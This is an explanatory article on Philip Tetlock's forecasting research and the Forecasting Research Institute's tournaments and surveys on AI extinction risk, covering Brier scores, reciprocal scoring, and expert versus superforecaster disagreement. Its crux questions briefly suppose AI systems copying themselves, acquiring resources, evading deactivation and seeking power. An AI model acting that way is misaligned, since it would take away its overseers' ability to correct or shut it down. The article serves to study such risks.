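# Philip Tetlock, from doubting long-range forecasts to running AI risk tournaments

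## Tetlock's evidence against long-range forecasts, and why he tried them anyway (1984–2022)

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent four decades measuring how well people predict political and economic events. He became known for showing that experts predict these events poorly and for doubting that anyone can predict them far in advance. Yet since 2022 he has helped run tournaments in which people estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity by 2100.

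His main measure is the Brier score. The score on a question is (f − x)², where f is the probability a forecaster gives to an event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. (An older version of the formula doubles these numbers.) Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every event the long-run average, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock therefore also measures discrimination, the skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that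 don't.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock dates his forecasting research to 1984, when he had just won tenure at Berkeley and Americans were arguing bitterly about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving Moscow into a harder line, while conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Neither camp foresaw Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, but both easily explained them afterwards. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that this made him want to record experts' predictions and wait for the outcomes.

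Tetlock began with specialists on the Soviet Union, widened the project to some sixty countries, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. A review of *Superforecasting*, the popular book he wrote ten years later with the journalist Dan Gardner, says the project collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, but other accounts give about 28,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately. Questions typically offered three possible futures and so required three estimates, according to the 2005 book's appendix, which is quoted in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* A third of 82,361 is about 27,450, which is close to the smaller figure.

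Each expert judged four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. They forecast whether the ruling party would lose, keep or strengthen its majority, and whether growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same. With three options per question, Tetlock could compare their forecasts with chance by assigning each option a probability of one third. The experts typically had a doctorate and about twelve years in their field, but they barely beat chance, according to Collins's summary of the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates. They were more confident inside their own specialty but only a little more accurate. Tetlock told EA Global that when the experts claimed to be 85% sure, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

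According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, simply projecting each country's recent trend forward beat all the human forecasters, and formal statistical models did better still. Tetlock's own later summary is milder, saying that experts had trouble beating such simple rules on changes of leader, policy and the economy. He also came to dislike the joke that made the book famous, that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner limit the finding to "many" of the questions and add that experts beat chance most easily when looking only one year ahead. When British politicians used the book to dismiss expert warnings about Brexit, Tetlock called this a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why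 keep your politics secret*.

The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it to every new case. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand schemes and combine evidence from different places. Foxes scored higher on both calibration and discrimination. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Accuracy fell fastest among hedgehogs who made five-year forecasts in their own specialty. Tetlock blamed the long wait for feedback, which left them free to follow their theories, and he returned to that diagnosis in his later designs.

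### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock next studied how good people could become at forecasting with help. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament from September 2011 to June 2015. Five teams of scientists had to submit probabilities every morning, on nearly 500 questions in all. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited more than 20,000 volunteers over the four years.

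IARPA hoped teams would beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year, according to the master class published by Edge (2015). Its Brier score was 60% lower than the control group average's that year and 78% lower the next. After two years IARPA dropped the other teams.

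Tetlock and Mellers ran the project as a set of experiments, so some of its lessons are firmer than others. They gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training in probability, and Kokotajlo reports that this alone improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. People in teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Each year the researchers also named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and grouped them together for the following year. About 70% kept that rank from one year to the next, far more than luck would explain.

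The traits superforecasters shared are correlated with accurate forecasting but may not cause it. Superforecasters scored well on tests of abstract reasoning, treated their beliefs as hypotheses, revised them often and could tell a 55% chance from a 45% one. Tetlock ranks commitment to self-improvement as the strongest predictor, about three times as powerful as intelligence, but Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that ranking and couldn't find it, or a definition of the trait.

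Part of the project's success came from how it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1. The reasoning for the push is that if five advisers each say 70% based on different information, together they know more than any one of them, so the true figure may be nearer 85%. One expert told Kokotajlo that the gains from pushing the figure were a fluke. A correction in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* replaces the word "superforecasters" with the project's best method of combining forecasts.

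All this concerns the near future, since most questions ran for more than a month and less than a year. Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters can see three months to a year and a half ahead, but cannot "peer decades into the future".

### Five, ten and twenty-five years out

People often quote two stronger claims from *Superforecasting* together. The first is that in Tetlock's earlier research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". The second is that there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. Tetlock attributes the limit to the butterfly effect, in which tiny causes have large effects. His example is Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor whose suicide in 2010 set off the Arab Spring. Observers could have called Tunisia a powder keg in any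 of the preceding decades.

The five-year statement is based on data, but accuracy declined less than it suggests. Open Philanthropy listed the 2005 book's figures for experts' short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term forecasts (mostly three to five). By the book's conversion, the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency grew from about 15 percentage points in the short term to 16 in the long term. The share of the variation in outcomes that experts predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Experts were close to chance at five years largely because their short-term forecasts were already close to chance.

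The ten-year statement rests on a lack of data. By 2005 only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones. Tetlock later wrote that the book had "no data bearing directly on that controversy", the dispute over forecasts beyond three or five years. The butterfly argument gives a reason to expect forecasts at that range to fail, but he had not measured their accuracy.

The deadlines for most of the 25-year forecasts had passed by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored two sets of them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988 and 1997, small groups had estimated the chance that each of 21 states or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

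The researchers wanted questions of medium difficulty. Asking who will be the American president in 25 years would favour the sceptics because nobody can know, while asking whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would favour the optimists because the answer is too easy. Things that change slowly, and for partly known reasons, are moderately hard to predict. An engineer cannot name the day a house will slide down a hill but can say how the slope and soil affect the risk. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases changed.

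On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than well-educated non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a rule based on how often change actually occurred. They were not simply alarmists, since they were wrong 23% of the time when they put an event above 50%, compared with 45% for the non-specialists. On borders, there was no real difference between the specialists (0.097) and the non-specialists (0.092), and errors grew with time two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

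Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the underlying science. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, and forecasters can learn a lot by asking whether the state has an active programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions stop it. Political science has fewer durable principles for predicting when a border will move. They did not test this explanation, but they do give a good reason to reject haste as the cause, since it should have hurt both groups equally.

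So some skill can last 25 years, on questions selected to give skill a chance to show. But the evidence is thin. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country and used a scale so coarse that 65% of their answers were zero.

The most useful result for anyone interested in human extinction is about nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out, and a single run of history cannot show whether the world was safe or lucky. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same figure, 40% and 42%, so knowing which had the better record did not narrow the estimate.

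### The 2022 plan for existential risk

Despite this evidence, Tetlock argued to EA Global that planning requires forecasts: "What are you planning for if you can't forecast very much?" Governments make long-range plans anyway, on climate for instance, and those plans contain forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. He proposed connecting the distant future to questions that people could score soon. In 2015 he had asked specialists what they would expect to see early on if AI were going to upend white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. They named events such as a program beating the world champion at the board game Go, which happened in 2016, and the automation of half of American accounting jobs by 2020. He concluded that this future was coming, but more slowly than some had thought. He acknowledged that the method depends on the specialists having picked the right signs, and he did not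 think superforecasting was yet ready to guide large decisions.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock turned the idea into a design for a new kind of tournament on threats to humanity's survival. They listed ten difficulties that earlier tournaments could not handle.

| Difficulty | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| The questions that matter take decades to settle; the quick ones may not matter | Combine early warning signs with rewards for predicting other forecasters' long-range estimates |
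| Nobody has a rigorous way to pick informative questions | Have teams build trees of linked questions and rank the trees |
| Bare numbers persuade few people | Reward explanations that move a rival team's forecasts closer to the truth |
| Policymakers want to know what to do now | Estimate how far each policy would cut the risk if it took effect at once, and compare by cost |
| Nobody knows which mix of generalists and specialists works best | Test differently composed teams against each other |
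| The work is long and hard | Try out blends of money and public recognition |
| People handle tiny probabilities badly, and the Brier score hardly notices | Use finer scales and a logarithmic score |
| Forecasters lack practice with extreme risks | Train them in simulated worlds |
| Tournaments can become insular | Compare results with markets, statistical models and prominent experts |
| Findings might help someone cause a catastrophe | Screen the questions, and slow down when leading scientists raise the alarm |

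Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1 in 100 chance, another gives it 1 in 1,000, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, almost a tie. A logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability each person gave to what happened, separates them more clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who had given the disaster zero chance would score negative infinity.

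A question tree breaks a long-range forecast into forecasts that depend on nearer events. In one example, with invented figures, the first question is whether AI will be strong at software engineering by 2030. If so, forecasters give a 45% chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045, and if not, 10%. Further branches lead to a forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Karger and colleagues rate each branching question by an "evidence ratio", which is the gap between the average forecasts on its two branches divided by the typical spread of opinion within a branch. A question scores well if its answer would change the average forecast a lot and leave forecasters in close agreement. One with no bearing on the outcome, such as whether the Red Sox win the World Series, would score about zero.

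The oldest objection to long-range forecasting is that accuracy soon falls to chance as forecasts look further ahead, so money would do more good making institutions robust against any shock. Karger and colleagues reply that robustness is expensive, and that somebody must choose which shocks to prepare for first, which involves probabilities whether or not they are stated. But they also advise policymakers to be wary of very long-run forecasts and to treat survival as a chain of problems lasting five to ten years each. They estimate the benefit as a cut in extinction risk from 10% to 5.7%, compared with 8% under ordinary advice, and call this estimate "guesswork".

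### Reciprocal scoring

The device that holds the plan together is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts where the true answer comes too late to pay on. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them at random into two teams that cannot talk to each other.
2. Each team studies a question, say the number of deaths from engineered pandemics over the next 25 years, and makes its forecast.
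3. Each team also predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. Within days the organisers compare predictions with medians, and pay people more the closer they came.

One risk is that forecasters might settle on an answer that takes little effort. In an example from the paper's appendix, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if their estimates of pandemic deaths agree. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers wins if everyone picks it. But if all three believe that Anna will work hard whatever happens, and that hard work leads everyone to the same figure, then only 500 million can win, and Bob and Charlie can best predict Anna's answer by working hard too.

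In a formal version, each forecaster gets a private clue about the truth. The forecaster wants to be close to the truth and, because of the prize, close to the average of the others, so the best answer is a weighted mix of a guess about the truth and a guess about what the others will say. If everyone's clues are unbiased, the two guesses are the same and the forecaster does best by answering honestly. A bigger prize then makes forecasters try harder.

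The argument depends on that "if". If every forecaster starts from the same mistake, the teams will predict each other perfectly and collect the full reward. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". The error will come to light if events eventually settle the question, but it never will for policies that nobody carries out. An earlier experiment by Karger, Tetlock and others found that people predicting each other were often as accurate as people predicting the world, but it used short-run questions. The 2022 paper leaves open how quickly that similarity fades over decades. The assumption is questionable for superforecasters who have trained together and read the same sources.

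### The Forecasting Research Institute

Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit to donate part of their wealth, paid for the 2022 paper. Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Templeton Foundation paid for the scoring of the old 25-year forecasts. In the scoring study, Tetlock lists affiliations with both his university and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he co-founded and serves as chief scientist. FRI's work on AI now includes repeated surveys of experts and tests of AI systems as forecasters. The first large trial of the new methods was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022.

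## The 2022 tournament and the dispute over AI extinction (2022–2024)

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and drew 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. (FRI's pages are inconsistent about which group numbered 80 and which 89.) The experts included AI researchers from leading companies and universities, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. The questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, over periods from a few years to the end of the century.

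Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), FRI then put superforecasters into online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later it merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. This let FRI compare participants' forecasts before and after superforecasters and experts debated each other.

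FRI rewarded accuracy. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design also encouraged participants to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. For the questions about 2100, FRI used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted one another's forecasts.

### The gap

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction as AI ending humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median forecasts.

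| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The AI experts' median was almost six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Experts also rated every other extinction risk, including nuclear and biological ones, as more likely than superforecasters did, but the gap was much wider for AI. The groups often agreed about the near future. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030.

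Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Tetlock usually settles disputes by waiting and scoring both sides, but here that would reveal almost nothing. If AI has not ended humanity by 2100, a forecaster who said 3% gets a Brier score of 0.03², or 0.0009, and one who said 0.38% gets 0.0038², or about 0.00001. The difference, roughly 0.0009, is less than a tenth of what someone gains by saying 49% instead of 50% about an event that doesn't happen. The logarithmic score helps little, at −0.030 against −0.004. It would separate the two forecasters clearly only if extinction occurred, when almost no one would be alive to do the scoring.

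Surviving the century would also be weak evidence for the lower forecast. Someone who in 2022 thought the true chance was equally likely to be 3% or 0.38% should, after a century without extinction, give the lower figure a probability of only 50.7%. Accuracy on nearer-term questions has not settled the dispute either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025.

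### Why the groups stayed apart

Months of trading arguments should have brought participants' views closer together if they had weighed evidence as probability theory requires. In their 2025 article, Karger, Tetlock and three colleagues suggest that participants instead behaved like "boundedly rational agents searching for confirmatory evidence", and did so more when the risk of an embarrassing score was further in the future.

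Their evidence comes from the participants most worried about AI, who made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

This account resembles the description of hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment*, who did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty because they applied one big theory with too much confidence. But the pattern in the XPT could have another cause, since someone who had correctly spotted a danger that others missed would also make extreme long-range forecasts and might overestimate how many people agreed. The evidence also covers only one side, and superforecasters may have looked for confirmation just as much.

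Self-selection could produce part of the gap. People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers, and they then work among colleagues who share the fear. Some readers of the XPT results suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. Self-selection would fit the finding that experts were gloomier than superforecasters about every extinction risk. But it would have to be stronger in AI research than in nuclear or biological research to explain why the gap was so much wider for AI.

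Superforecasters also rely heavily on base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly, so a forecast based on those facts starts with a risk of extinction near zero. Worried experts instead point out that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. More data would not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about which past cases resemble advanced AI.

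### Complaints about the tournament

Several critics thought the debate had been too shallow to test anything. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued that many participants had probably never heard the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months spent partly on other questions was too short to absorb it. Damien Laird, in a post-mortem of the tournament, noted that teams wrote fewer comments and messages as it went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted forgetting that smart people still thought AI was mostly hype, and being unprepared to argue with them.

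FRI says its experts included well-published AI researchers from top laboratories, which answers part of this criticism. Participants worked in separate groups, so McCluskey may not have met them. But their presence in the tournament does not show that every team heard a good case for worrying about AI. FRI responded with a second study, in which fewer people spent more time on a single question.

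### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with 22 participants. Rosenberg and colleagues, again including Tetlock, reported the results in 2024. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

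The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. For the 11 concerned participants, FRI looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts. Because FRI chose both groups for their opinions, the gap between them does not show how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general.

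The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe was a broader category than extinction in the XPT, because it also included a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

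The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them.

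Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When FRI asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers mostly matched the arguments the other side gave. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the critics' explanation in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because some participants still felt misunderstood and a person can summarise an argument without fully absorbing it. The sceptics had also kept their low forecasts through the XPT, so FRI had picked people who were unlikely to change their minds.

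### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a shorter-term question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger one. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four questions. Almost all the questions had deadlines around 2030.

The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the large question from the answer to the small one. In their example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. She will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. (Her two later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must average to her current 20%.) This question would provide about 2% of the information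 she could get from an infallible oracle, but it would still rank among the best cruxes for the concerned group.

A related measure, the value of discrimination, shows whether two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table gives the result for the middle pair on each question.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned group's median chance | Expected change in disagreement |
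|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% | 25% | 5.35% less |
| An AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 2.81% less |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 11.5% | 2.11% less |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 2.01% less |
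| The computing needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.43% less |
| World economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% | 5.34% more |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 10.33% more |

The top question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find such abilities. The middle pair on this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake, who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and a concerned participant called Yael, who gave it 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, Blake's would fall to 0.196% and Yael's to 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19 points.

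Blake put the chance that evaluators would find dangerous abilities at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. Weighting the two future gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. (The table's 5.35% comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.) The pair would move further apart if evaluators found dangerous abilities. They expect to converge only because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would reassure Yael.

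The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising a forecast from 0.1% to 1% if the evaluators found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. No question could have had a high chance of moving the sceptics far. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then exceed 0.1%.

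The wording of the top question is also a problem, because two people could picture different events and so give different probabilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong asked what evading deactivation required. It might mean only that other copies of the AI start up when one is switched off, or that the AI breaks into secure computing clusters, which is far harder.

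Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether five alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would learn nothing from such a change. The researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and if they don't, the gap between the groups will widen, because the concerned participants will become more worried while most sceptics keep their current views.

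Some popular subjects of argument turned out not to matter. Whether American growth would average 4% a year until 2030 had no value of information for the median person in either group. Explosive world growth mattered more, but ten of the 22 people thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

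All these figures rest on conditional forecasts, and there is little evidence that people make those well. FRI twice asked concerned participants how likely they would think a catastrophe was if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median answer was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the longer one. They had also said that new policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet some lowered them when politicians began to pay attention. With so few participants, the researchers could not reliably separate most of the cruxes from one another. They also never asked what people would think if several of these events happened together, which might change forecasts more than any single one.

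### Different pictures of the world, and the centuries after 2100

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is not specifically about AI. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight because they saw advanced AI as too unlike anything in the past for base rates to help.

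One concerned participant described the split as "default-success" against "default-failure". A sceptic treats extinction as the outcome that needs explaining and multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for it to happen, while a concerned person does the same for survival and the things that must go right. In an invented example, four things that must go wrong, each 20% likely, give a 0.16% risk of extinction, and three things that must go right, each 90% likely, give a 27% risk. Both calculations are valid, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

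The groups were much closer on some longer-range questions. FRI asked about powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. It also asked about severe outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
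| Severe outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe outcome at any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole period. Sceptics expected the long delay after 2100 because they thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. Three of the 11 thought AI would never displace humans in this way.

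Part of the agreement comes from changing the question, since a world of miserable people is a different outcome from a world with no people. There is also even less evidence for forecasts about the year 3023 than for forecasts about 2100, and the longest forecasts Tetlock has scored covered 25 years. One sceptic, known as Gus, cited Tetlock's early view that forecasts of this kind are very unreliable.

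The sceptics' answers show that they did not think AI was safe. Gus considered a 1% risk high. Another sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

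## Checking the AI forecasts and repeating the questions (2025–2026)

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, including some on AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and clean energy. FRI compared the superforecasters' accuracy with that of experts answering questions in their own field. It also compared both groups with a sample of educated members of the public and with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

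The two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Individual participants did not beat either rule, much as the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* had failed to beat simple trends. The questions favored the rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend.

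On AI, both groups expected too little. Three of the questions used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
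| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about passages thousands of words long) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal level five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives about 0.84. The experts did better, but both scores were close to 1, the worst possible.

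Both groups made the opposite error on clean energy, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and clean energy, so they were more accurate only on AI.

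### Short-range accuracy and the risk of extinction

FRI had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would indicate whose long-range forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four bands by accuracy and compared the bands' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

So neither the worried nor the unworried have a better overall record yet. But the result does not prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and rough measurement pushes any correlation towards zero. FRI had also recruited people for their expertise or forecasting record, which left few poor forecasters for comparison.

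Someone worried about AI might prefer to count only the four AI results. The experts gave each of them between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. General improvement in language models lifted all four, so a forecaster who missed it was likely to be wrong four times, and the four results together provide little more evidence than one would. Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but that calculation is valid only if the results are independent.

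Even strong evidence about the speed of AI progress would do little to settle how likely extinction is. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Faster progress mostly confirms what they expected, though it could leave less time to make AI safe.

The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

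### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 FRI began putting new questions to a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in a three-year series of roughly monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. FRI looked for the kind of people policymakers would consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys. Tetlock is one of the paper's 23 authors. FRI publishes its summaries of later surveys, or "waves", under its own name.

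Most questions ask for a quantity at a given date, and panellists express their uncertainty by giving several figures. The median expert's central forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. The experts also gave a figure they thought had a 75% chance of being reached or passed, typically 9%. FRI sets out in advance how it will settle each question, for instance by using FBI figures on losses from cybercrime. Once questions are settled, it can see which panellists were most accurate and what they believe about questions that remain open. Panellists also explain their reasoning, and FRI has turned some common answers to open-ended questions into forecasting questions for a later wave.

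The experts disagreed widely in the first three waves, but the groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. About half of the total variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

In *There's a Better Way to Predict Where AI Is Headed*, an essay published by Bloomberg Law on 12 December 2025, Tetlock contrasted the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who expects AI to exceed human intelligence by 2030, with sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun and with people who warn of an investment bubble. "We can do better than this," he wrote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the essay presents LEAP as a way to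 bring precise, policy-relevant predictions into a debate full of overconfident claims. Tetlock had the same complaint about the 1980s debates about the Soviet Union.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One of LEAP's early headline findings was less precise than it looked. The first survey wave described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. FRI first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

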